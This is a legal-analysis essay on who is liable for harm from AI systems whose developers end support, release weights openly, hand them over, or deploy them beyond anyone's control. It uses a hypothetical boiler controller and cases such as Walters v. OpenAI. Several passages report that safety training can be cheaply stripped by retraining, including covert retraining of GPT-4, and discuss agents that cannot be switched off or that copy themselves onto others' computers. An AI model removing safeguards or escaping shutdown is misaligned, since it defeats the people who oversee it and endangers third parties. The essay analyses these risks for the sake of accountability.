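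The Supreme Court of Texas chose the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned against this, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict for Martinez because the jury had evidence that a safer tyre design was available. On that reasoning, a label about hot water would not excuse the boiler firm for leaving out a temperature limiter that cost 5.

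Under Article 7 of the EU directive, courts consider a product's instructions and presentation when deciding whether it is defective. But the recitals add that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A developer that publishes a long list of things its model might do wrong should not expect the list to protect it.

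### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings are more effective when the harm depends on somebody believing an AI system's output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, *AI one year on*, 2026). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

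A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. In the order quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the judge considered a reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, knew from experience that it made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he established that the allegation was false. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the legal standard gives the reader "time for reflection", which made it easier for OpenAI to win.

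Walters had not accepted any terms, so OpenAI could not have used a disclaimer to remove his claim. The warnings to Riehl instead helped to show that nobody had believed anything false about Walters.

The ruling supports warnings less strongly than it first appears to. The law firm Benesch summarises it as holding that the output was not defamatory because OpenAI explicitly warns its users, but the order as Goldman quotes it also relies on what this unusually well-informed reader knew. The case would have been much harder if the reader had trusted ChatGPT and repeated the allegation to a million people. Walters also lost because he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and because he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman thinks the claim was so poor that the ruling offers only limited guidance. A writer for the think tank AEI (2025) is more enthusiastic, arguing that the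 decision encourages companies to warn users repeatedly and to reduce errors.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court was less persuaded by the argument that users should check what an AI system tells them. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results. Searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, could produce an overview that began "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and to companies with which it had no connection. None of the web pages that Google cited made that link.

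Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker is not normally excused just because further research could refute the statement. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview was complete in itself, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable. Google provided an explanatory box, but users had to click three dots to open it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

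| | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Repeated, and the reader had seen it | No indication of unreliability in the overview |
| Reader the court considered | A journalist who knew ChatGPT's faults | Ordinary users |
| What the claimant wanted | Damages, which required proof of fault | An order to stop, which did not |

These differences explain much of the contrast, so the Munich court might have been more sympathetic if Google had displayed a prominent warning above each overview. It might still have ruled against Google, because its main reason was that the overview was the company's own statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, believes several German courts are converging on this view. That may be premature, because the Munich decision is an interim one by a trial court. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports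 that Google is set to appeal, and the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a debate that is still emerging.

If courts give warnings too little weight, developers may withdraw useful products because they cannot eliminate every error. Judge Cason had this concern, and held that treating OpenAI as negligent merely because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes would amount to strict liability. In response to a similar argument, the Munich court said that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible. Schneier estimates that AI Overviews could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries a second, but his calculation assumes that every Google search generates an overview. He would be content if liability forced Google to make serious errors extremely rare.

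The Munich court also relied on the fact that only Google could influence the algorithms behind its overviews. A developer that had given up control could try to distinguish its case on that ground. But the court also held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, which a developer can't undo by giving up control. An order to stop would be useless against a developer that can't stop the system, but an order to pay damages doesn't require control.

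### Can announcing the loss of control backfire?

The neighbour's lawyer can show the firm's notice to the jury, since a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. The American rule that keeps repairs made after an accident out of evidence would not apply, because the firm sent the notice eight months before the accident.

The notice proves that the firm knew it could no longer repair the controllers, but not that the firm knew about overheating. The notice also suggests that somebody at the firm expected claims, although companies disclaim liability so routinely that a jury may not infer much from this. *Walters* gives the firm some support, since a company isn't careless merely because it knows its product can go wrong. But Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while the neighbour can point to a cheap temperature limiter.

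A more specific notice, like an advertisement that calls a product experimental, would both help and hurt the firm. If the firm had told owners that their controllers might learn to overheat the tank, it could better defend a claim for failure to warn. But the neighbour could use the notice to prove that the danger was apparent in February 2028, when the firm could still have sent a final update to cap the temperature. If the firm knew about the danger and deliberately gave up its only way to fix it remotely, an American jury might also award punitive damages.

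The firm still has good reason to disclose a known danger. Its emails and test results would probably reveal what it knew anyway, and it would then have to explain why it told nobody. The vague notice it sent may be the worst choice, because it discloses the loss of control without giving owners anything to do about it.

### The boiler notice against the owner, the installer and the neighbour

The owner bought the controller in February 2027 and received the notice a year later. A seller cannot ordinarily change the terms of a completed sale by sending the buyer a letter, so the notice takes away none of the owner's rights. The terms the owner accepted during set-up are more likely to limit those rights. In the United States, they might prevent the owner from recovering the controller's price or the higher energy bills. If the owner had been scalded instead of the neighbour, neither document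 would be likely to defeat the injury claim. The firm might argue that the owner ignored a warning, but the notice did not mention hot water.

Against the installer, the notice adds nothing to whatever contract the two businesses made, but that contract could be worth a great deal. Take the earlier division of fault in California, with 60% on the firm, 30% on the installer and 10% on the owner. This time everyone is solvent, and the installer bought the controller from the firm for 600 and resold it to the owner. The neighbour receives 400,000 whatever the trade contract provides, but the final cost falls very differently:

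| Terms between the firm and the installer | Firm | Installer | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 240,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Firm's liability to the installer capped at 600, and the neighbour collects mainly from the firm | 240,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| The same cap, but the neighbour collects mainly from the installer | 600 | 359,400 | 40,000 |
| Installer indemnifies the firm for everything | 0 | 360,000 | 40,000 |

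The cap helps the firm only if the neighbour claims against the installer first, because it limits only what the firm owes the installer. The last two rows also hold only if a court would enforce the clauses despite the firm's own carelessness. An installer offered such terms should check whether its insurance covers the losses they would leave it with.

The notice does not work as a disclaimer against the neighbour in the United States, the EU or the UK. It also fails as a warning, because it gave the owner no reason to check the tank. If the owner had ignored a clear instruction to check the tank's temperature every month, an American jury might have moved 20 percentage points of fault from the firm to the owner. That would have reduced the firm's final share from 240,000 to 160,000, provided the owner could pay the difference. In the EU, the owner's carelessness would not reduce what the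 firm owed the neighbour.

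## Giving up control by open release, handover or unstoppable deployment

The boiler firm gave up control in the simplest way, by ending support. A developer can also publish a system for anyone to copy, hand it to a customer who adapts it, run it on infrastructure that nobody can switch off, or put it in a company with no money. The method makes a big difference to an injured person. A customer who takes over a system can usually repair it and may be able to pay for the harm it does, but nobody can repair a system that is outside everyone's control.

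| How the developer gives up control | Whom an injured person can sue | Evidence of intent that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ends support | The developer, for the original design or for leaving carelessly | Messages showing that it knew of a danger, or timed its exit to avoid claims |
| Publishes the model | The publisher, for dangers it could foresee at release, and any business that builds the model into a product | Test results, and plans to make money from the release |
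| Hands it to a customer who adapts it | The customer for its changes, and the developer for original faults and changes it approved | Contracts, manuals and support messages about the adaptation |
| Runs it where nobody can switch it off | The people who built and launched it, and anyone who still governs it | Statements that the aim was to escape regulators or courts |
| Puts it in a company without assets | That company, and sometimes its owners | Records of why the owners set it up and how much money they gave it |

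An injured person can win a claim in negligence or product liability without proving bad intent. Evidence of it still helps, because a developer that had future victims in mind when it planned to give up control will struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable, and an American jury may add punitive damages.

### Publishing the model

In an *open-weight* release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can later delete the weights from its own website, but it can't recall downloaded copies, switch them off or see what people do with them.

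The European Union's 2024 directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Recital 14 of the text lawmakers had agreed by September 2024 (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models may not qualify, because some licences prohibit certain uses or exclude large competitors, and many developers publish the weights but not the training code or data.

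The requirement that the supply be non-commercial excludes more developers. Under the recital, posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit usually isn't either. But supply becomes commercial if the developer charges a price, or takes personal data and uses it for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Software that is given away can still be covered, because the directive also applies to products that a business supplies free of charge.

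A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service is therefore in a doubtful position. The European Commission draws a similar line in its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the guidance treats selling software, offering paid enterprise editions and using software to earn money from services as commercial. A court applying the liability directive need not follow this guidance but could reasonably consult it.

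A publisher might instead argue that its weights are not a product, since recital 13 excludes "the mere source code of software" as information. This argument seems weak for a model that is ready to run, because every program, like a file of weights, does nothing until someone runs it.

When a business builds exempt software into something it sells, the business is liable for defects in that software and the software's author is not. Suppose a volunteer wrote the boiler controller's learning program and published it for free, and the firm installed it in all 10,000 units. The neighbour would sue the firm, as before. The directive would not apply to the volunteer, who never placed a product on the market, but the neighbour could still bring any negligence claim available under national law. If the homeowner had instead downloaded the program and installed it privately, nobody might be liable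 for it under the directive.

American product liability law has no equivalent exemption. But strict liability applies only to those in the business of supplying products, so a volunteer would usually avoid it too. A company that publishes models as part of its business has less protection. Either could face a negligence claim for releasing something with a danger they should have foreseen.

### When others change the system

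*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines downstream developers, the people and companies that modify someone else's model. There are many of them. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models at the time, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others.

A modification can make a model more dangerous by removing a safeguard or adding an ability. Researchers have cheaply undone models' safety training while keeping most of their abilities. In one experiment that Williams and her co-authors describe, researchers used OpenAI's interface to covertly retrain GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. In another, retraining on harmless, widely used data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. Adding abilities can also be cheap. In a study they cite, most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in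 training computation would have, and retraining typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These findings make it hard for the original developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss of its safeguards. They also give the downstream developer an excuse, since a company that retrains a model on ordinary customer-service records may not realise that it has weakened the safeguards. But that company can test the retrained model before using it, and knows what the model is for. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer may find the risks easier to foresee when it adapts a model to a particular field. For example, a clinic that retrains a general model to suggest drug doses can predict dosing errors much better than the model's original developer.

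Researchers found verifiable examples of concrete harm from downstream modification "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is difficult to prove that a modification was the cause. An open release makes this easier to prove, because the original weights remain public and a claimant's engineer can compare them with the modified version without the developer's help.

When a developer hands a system over to a single customer, liability also depends on what the developer approved. Suppose the boiler firm had fitted a temperature limit, but a landlord who bought 500 controllers retrained them to save more energy and disabled the limit, and the water then scalded a tenant's guest. If the landlord acted alone, the EU directive would probably treat the landlord as the manufacturer of the modified controllers, and the firm would have a good defence. If the firm had authorised the retraining, the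 modification would fall within the manufacturer's control, and the firm could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

Recital 18 provides that a manufacturer does not consent to an added component or service just by making it technically possible to connect one, or by failing to prohibit it. A court would probably take the same view of retraining, so the firm would not be responsible merely for making it possible. An email in which the firm's engineers helped the landlord disable the limit could therefore decide the case. Unfortunately, a firm that reviews its customers' modifications also takes on more liability under this rule than one that never looks at them.

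### Software that nobody can switch off

A *blockchain* is a shared record that many computers maintain, so no single operator can alter it or shut it down. A program stored on one, called a *smart contract*, can keep running without its author, who can also give up the power to change it. Some projects leave the remaining decisions to a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), whose members vote with digital tokens. Lawsuits over these projects are the closest thing to case law on developers who deliberately give up control, although they concern lost money, regulation and crime rather than physical injury.

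In 2021, the founders of the cryptocurrency trading platform bZx transferred it from their company to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, later accused the project of illegal trading. It quoted one founder saying that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The founders and their company settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO, by then renamed Ooki DAO. In 2023, a federal court in California ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000 and stop operating. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which can be sued without having registered as a company.

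The founder's remark would be very useful to a claimant. But the judgment is a weak precedent, because the DAO did not defend itself and the court ruled by default. The members could also still vote to change the software, so control had passed to them rather than disappeared.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* is closer to the boiler case because it is a negligence claim. A hacker tricked one of the project's developers into giving up access and stole about $55 million of users' money. Another federal court in California let the users' claim proceed in 2023. Fenwick reports that the court thought people who held voting tokens could count as members of a general partnership, which could make them personally liable for its debts.

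A third Californian case tested the idea against wealthier defendants. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens in Lido DAO, a service that helps people earn rewards on their cryptocurrency, and sued both the DAO and its large investors. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the defendants argued that Lido was just software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in November 2024. He began his ruling by saying the case was about people trying to "inoculate themselves from liability by creating novel legal arrangements".

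According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), the judge kept the investors Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because Samuels plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido, but dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it participated. Under the California statute quoted in JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, each partner is liable for everything the partnership owes unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and he left the partnership's exact form to be settled on fuller evidence.

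*Samuels* would help someone injured by an AI system that a group of people still governs. It would help less if nobody governed the system, because there would be no partners to hold liable. The different results for the investors also give people who fund such a project a reason not to help supervise it.

Tornado Cash comes closer to being software that nobody controls. It mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't trace them, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its core programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions statute covers property, and the court decided that programs nobody can own, change or exclude others from using are not property. The Treasury lifted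 the sanctions in March 2025.

Two of the software's developers were still convicted of crimes. In 2024, a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It rejected his argument that he could not control what the software did, reasoning that it worked as its makers had designed it. He appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Prosecutors had stressed that the developers still ran the website through which most people used the service. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

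*Van Loon* has little bearing on compensation, although it is sometimes read as a victory for developers who give up control. It addressed whether anyone owns a program today, not whether the program's author was careless in releasing it. The Dutch ruling is more relevant because it concerns the design decision itself, but it is a criminal judgment from one country about people who knew that criminals were using their software.

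The developers won in *Risley v. Uniswap*. Nessa Risley and others bought fraudulent tokens through Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. They couldn't identify the sellers, so they sued the company that developed the exchange, along with its investors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone had used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025, an appeals court upheld her decision on the federal securities claims but told her to reconsider the state-law claims. She dismissed those in March 2026.

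Her comparison shows how far the case can help an AI developer. The case would protect a company whose model someone else used to commit fraud, at least if the model worked properly and the company did not know about the fraud, but not the maker of a self-driving car that ran somebody over because it had learned to ignore red lights. Unlike the bank robber, the owner in the boiler case was using the controller to heat a house, and the harm came from how the controller did it.

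### AI agents with their own money

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes AI agents that would operate on blockchains independently of any human sponsor. Each would hold its own digital wallet, earn money from its services, and spend it on computing power and electricity. Nobody could stop such an agent by cancelling a subscription. Xu accepts that the agent could not be sued and that fining it would mean little. Instead, smart contracts would hold payments until the agent finished the work. An agent without other assets could stake its reputation, a public score based on past performance that would fall if it defaulted.

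This might work reasonably well between two agents trading small computing jobs, but lowering a score doesn't help a person with a burn pay their hospital bills. An agent with a ruined reputation might also create a new identity, which requires nobody's permission under Xu's scheme. Xu himself notes that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, so losing reputation would deter an agent only if someone had designed it to care about that.

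Requiring an agent to stake money before operating would be better. With a deposit of 400,000, one victim with the neighbour's injuries could recover in full, but a second would get nothing. A court or arbitrator would need the power to release the deposit, because a smart contract can check whether a computation is correct but not whether a neighbour has been scalded.

Another possibility is *sponsor liability*, under which an identifiable person or company must answer for each agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites a proposal by Shavit and colleagues that at least one human entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. This fits existing law more easily because a sponsor can be sued. It would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person who launches an agent and disappears, although businesses that sell computing power to agents could refuse to serve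 any without a sponsor. Xu's design would bypass even those businesses, which gives courts a good reason to treat launching such an agent as a decision that needs justifying.

### A company without assets

A developer may keep full technical control of a system and still limit how much it can be made to pay. Suppose the boiler firm had set up a subsidiary with 50,000 in the bank to make and sell the controllers. Shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally owe their company's debts. If the neighbour could recover only from the subsidiary, 350,000 of the 400,000 would go unpaid.

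Williams and colleagues point out a similar loophole in regulation. If the rules prohibited only the original developer from training on certain data, it could set up a separate subsidiary to do the prohibited training. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has the ultimate economic authority over the work. Liability law does not go that far, but the neighbour has several ways to reach the parent:

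- *The parent's own carelessness.* If its engineers designed the controller without a limiter, the neighbour can sue it for that directly.
- *The name on the box.* Under the EU directive, a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed or made, or who presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. American courts have a similar rule for companies that sell another's product as their own.
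- *Abuse of the separate company.* American courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, especially if they mixed the company's money with their own or gave it far too little for the risks it took. They do so reluctantly, and usually want evidence of something close to fraud.

Moving the business into an empty company *after* the sale would achieve much less, because the original firm sold the controllers and stays liable for them whoever owns the business later. Moving its money out of reach as well might not protect it, because most American states let creditors undo transfers made to avoid paying them, and some of these rules protect people whose claims arose after the transfer. Intent matters more here than for any other way of giving up control, so the emails explaining the transfer could help the neighbour more than the controller's logs.

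The EU directive can also help injured people when the manufacturer is hard to find. They can ask a shop or other distributor to identify a responsible business in the EU or the distributor's own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. A similar rule can apply to an online marketplace. If everyone liable is insolvent or no longer exists, member states can choose whether to compensate victims through national schemes.

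### If liability follows control

Because liability in these cases depends on control, developers have a reason to give up control. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who warned that under ordinary agency law, companies "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

The boiler figures show the effect. At a scald risk of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 controllers cause 400,000 of expected harm. The basic monitoring service costs 150,000 and prevents half of it. Leaving aside the cheaper temperature limiter, the firm would compare these costs:

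| Rule | Cost to the firm if it keeps the service | Cost to the firm if it closes the channel | What the firm will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability ends when control ends | 150,000 + 200,000 = 350,000 | 0 | Close the channel |
| Liability continues regardless of control | 150,000 + 200,000 = 350,000 | 400,000 | Keep the service |

Under the first rule, the firm saves 350,000 and other people suffer 400,000 of harm. The second rule leads the firm to the better choice. But if the second rule applied without limits, the firm would also have to pay when the landlord disabled the temperature limit. The firm could have prevented that only by refusing to sell to landlords or by locking the controllers so that nobody could adapt them.

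In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) look for the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. They argue that autonomous systems move control from users to producers, so producers should bear more of the liability, though operators should keep some because they decide whether and where to use the system. They were writing about the EU's 1985 directive, whose defence for later defects assumed that producers lose control of a product once they sell it. They considered that assumption a poor fit for products that need updates or keep learning.

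Splitting the loss between the parties can leave neither with enough reason to prevent it. Suppose either the boiler firm or the installer could add a safeguard that costs 30 per controller and avoids 40 of expected harm. One of them should add it. But if each expects to pay half of any damages, adding it would cost either party 30 and save it only 20, so neither does. Buiten and colleagues would prefer to make one party liable, ideally the one that can prevent the harm more cheaply, and let the two bargain over who takes the precaution.

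Sometimes both parties must be careful. A developer may need to build a safeguard that survives retraining, while the business that retrains the model needs to check that the safeguard still works. In an example from the same paper, an accident costing €1 million has a 3% chance of happening if both parties take care and a 5% chance if either doesn't. A careless party therefore adds 2 percentage points of risk, or €20,000 of expected harm. To make that party bear the full €20,000 on average, a court would charge it two-fifths of the loss, or €400,000, whenever an accident happens. If both were careless, they would pay €800,000 together, leaving the victim €200,000 short. A bigger difficulty, acknowledged in the paper, is that courts rarely know either probability.

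Knowing about the danger matters as well as being able to prevent it. If liability depended only on who could switch the controller off in October 2028, the loss would fall on the boiler owner, who knew least about what the controller might learn.

Developers can also manipulate any rule that depends on how much autonomy or control a product appears to have. Buiten and colleagues predict that if the law made producers liable for all harm from fully autonomous systems, producers would stop calling their products fully autonomous and write long manuals telling users to supervise them. The boiler firm's notice works in the opposite direction but is also meant to avoid liability.

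Kolt offers a more practical criterion. Liability for AI agents would depend on each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. A court would look at who had the safety test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and expertise to act. This largely removes the incentive to give up control, provided that "beforehand" includes the time before the developer gave it up. In February 2027 the boiler firm could have prevented the scald for 5 per controller, but it would again look powerless if a court considered only the day before the accident.

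The second half of Kolt's criterion is less satisfactory. It helps victims by directing claims towards defendants who can pay, but a company whose owners deliberately left it without money would score low. To prevent this, a court would have to count the resources of whoever set the company up. Kolt also doubts whether developers should be liable only for foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. Dropping that limit would help some victims, but it would burden developers who publish their work the most, since they can neither see nor stop what others do with it.

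### The case for open release

Developers may release a model openly for reasons other than avoiding responsibility. Publishing a model lets hospitals, small companies and researchers adapt it to needs that its developer lacks the time or knowledge to meet. Williams and colleagues add that downstream developers find and fix safety problems, and that people with access to a model's weights may be better able to manage the risks of their own changes than people who can only retrain it through a company's service. If original developers were held responsible for every modification, they might ban modifications or monitor their customers closely, which would harm privacy and leave a few large companies with more power.

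These are good reasons not to make publishers pay for everything others do with their models, but weaker reasons to excuse a danger the publisher could have found and fixed before release, especially as it can't recall the model afterwards. Williams and her co-authors expect that original developers will need to have some duties to limit the risks of modification, though they admit that many of the measures they list, such as monitoring users and revoking access, would be impractical for open models. What the developer does before release therefore matters more for these models.

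An open release can also leave a product safer than ending support would. If the boiler firm had published its software and repair keys when it closed the update channel in February 2028, it would have lost exclusive control, but a heating company could have added a temperature cap to any controller whose owner asked for one. Publication alone would not have protected the neighbour, because the owner didn't know that anything needed fixing, and it might have let a careless owner remove a safeguard. But a firm that had published the keys and told owners why they might need them would have a much better answer to the charge that it had abandoned a dangerous product.

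## Liability without proof of fault, in existing law and in new bills

Suppose a controller from the careful firm, the one that took every precaution worth its cost, scalds the neighbour anyway. The negligence claim fails, and so does a design claim in any state that requires a reasonable alternative design, because the neighbour's engineer can't think of one. (The neighbour might still win in the EU, where courts can presume a defect from an obvious malfunction, or in a state that uses the consumer-expectations test.)

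Elsewhere, the neighbour can recover the 400,000 only under a rule that makes somebody pay without proof of carelessness or a defect. Judges long ago created such rules for abnormally dangerous activities, wild animals and wrongs committed by employees, and lawyers have compared AI to all three.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the owners of an English mill hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old shafts under the reservoir and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had not been careless, but the House of Lords made them pay because they had collected something on their land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts developed a similar rule for blasting, storing explosives and comparable work.

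Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second)* tells courts to weigh six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* on physical harm reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Heating water at home fails the second requirement because nearly everyone does it, and a 1 in 20,000 risk of a scald is probably not significant enough to meet the first.

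The case for liability without proof of fault is stronger for an agent that can break into computer systems, because it could shut down a hospital. A claimant would still have to show that reasonable care could not have removed the danger. The Hugging Face intrusion is mixed evidence on that point, because OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests.

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Huge numbers of people use AI models, but only a few companies train the most powerful ones. The *Restatement*'s commentary suggests that the small number of companies may not be enough for a claimant to show that the activity is uncommon. It treats the transmission of electricity as common, although few companies do it, because power lines are everywhere.

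A developer that has given up control can also argue that it was no longer carrying on any activity when the accident happened. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic and flammable chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, and that the rule concerns dangerous activities, not dangerous substances. Courts have also mostly refused to apply the rule to companies that make and sell handguns. A claimant could reply that releasing a dangerous model is itself the activity, but no American appeals court appears to have accepted this.

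### Wild animals, including after they escape

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that if your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour must compensate you however careful they were. He compares developing frontier AI to keeping a tiger and to blasting with dynamite.

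In the animal cases, past good behaviour is no defence. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a circus elephant frightened by a small dog injured a performer. The English judge accepted that this elephant was about as tame as a cow but still held the circus strictly liable because elephants are a dangerous species. If courts treated hacking agents the same way, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had behaved well in every test.

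The keeper also remains liable after the animal escapes, even if a stranger carelessly left the cage open. The *Restatement (Second)* makes an exception only for a native animal that has gone back to living wild. This is probably the best precedent in the older law for holding someone liable after they lose control. The exception would be hard to apply to an AI agent that copies itself onto strangers' computers, because it has no natural habitat to return to.

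But the rule applies to whoever possesses the animal. If someone sells a tiger to a zoo, liability passes to the zoo. On that reasoning, the boiler firm passed the risk to each homeowner in February 2027, a year before it closed the update channel. The comparison fits a developer much better if its agents escape from its own systems, or if it launches an agent that nobody else takes charge of.

A heating controller is also more like a dog than a tiger, because most controllers are harmless and a few turn out to be dangerous. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous, and nobody knew that the controller had become dangerous. Many states have replaced that rule for dog bites.

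### Employers and employees

An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee carefully. Courts sometimes apply this rule to strikingly disobedient behaviour. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship at night turned wheels on the wall of a dry dock, flooding part of the dock and damaging both it and the ship. A federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a foreseeable risk of keeping a ship there. Courts could reason similarly about a company whose AI agent misbehaved while doing its job.

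The comparison is imperfect because the employer's liability depends on the employee having done something wrong. An AI system can't commit a tort, so a court would have to invent a standard, perhaps by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. That test might work for an agent that sends money to the wrong account, but it is less helpful for a boiler controller, which does a job that people don't do by hand.

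The rule would also make the wrong party liable. An employer is whoever directs the work, which in the boiler case would be the homeowner. If a court instead treated the firm as the employer, the firm could still avoid liability by closing the update channel, since that resembles a dismissal and employers are not liable for what former employees do. Relying on this comparison would therefore reward developers for giving up control.

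Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or companies. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which person or company should be liable.

Under a general rule of French law, whoever has custody of a thing, meaning the power to use, direct and control it, is liable for the harm it does, without proof of fault. The neighbour could therefore probably recover from the homeowner, and in practice from the homeowner's insurer. The rule would do little to deter the firm, because the homeowner would probably be the one with custody.

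### Weil's argument

Weil said in October 2026 that when AI agents do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted from a Bloomberg report in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil is right that this could happen, because hacking law requires intent, which an agent's developer may lack, and a careful developer is not negligent. But many developers will not have been careful, so the remark does not show that victims of AI agents usually have no claim. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for legal changes that would make AI companies answer for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks.

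The main argument for strict liability is that negligence law covers only precautions that a claimant can identify and prove. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, and to delay a release if it can't find any. Desai argues in *'Strict liability'* that the rule would also be fairer, because it would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. Strict liability would also spare victims the cost of proving what happened inside a laboratory.

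Strict liability still fails if the harm is too large for anyone to pay. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction and the collapse of the legal system, but also an accident that kills a million people, since no plausible insurance policy would cover the damages. A developer that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cause damages a thousand times greater.

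Weil's solution is to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that might have been a disaster. Let *q* be the chance that a model causes a disaster with losses of *H*, and *p* the chance that the same weakness causes a smaller accident for which the developer can pay. To make the developer bear the risk of the disaster, a court would add damages of

*D* = *q* × *H* / *p*

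whenever the smaller accident happens. For example, suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The expected loss is $10 million. If the smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, *D* is $1 billion.

This is an elegant way to make developers take account of a disaster before it happens, but *D* is only as accurate as the estimate of *q*. If one expert put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, *D* would be $10 billion or $100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing. A billion-dollar award might also bankrupt a smaller developer, which would again remove much of the incentive.

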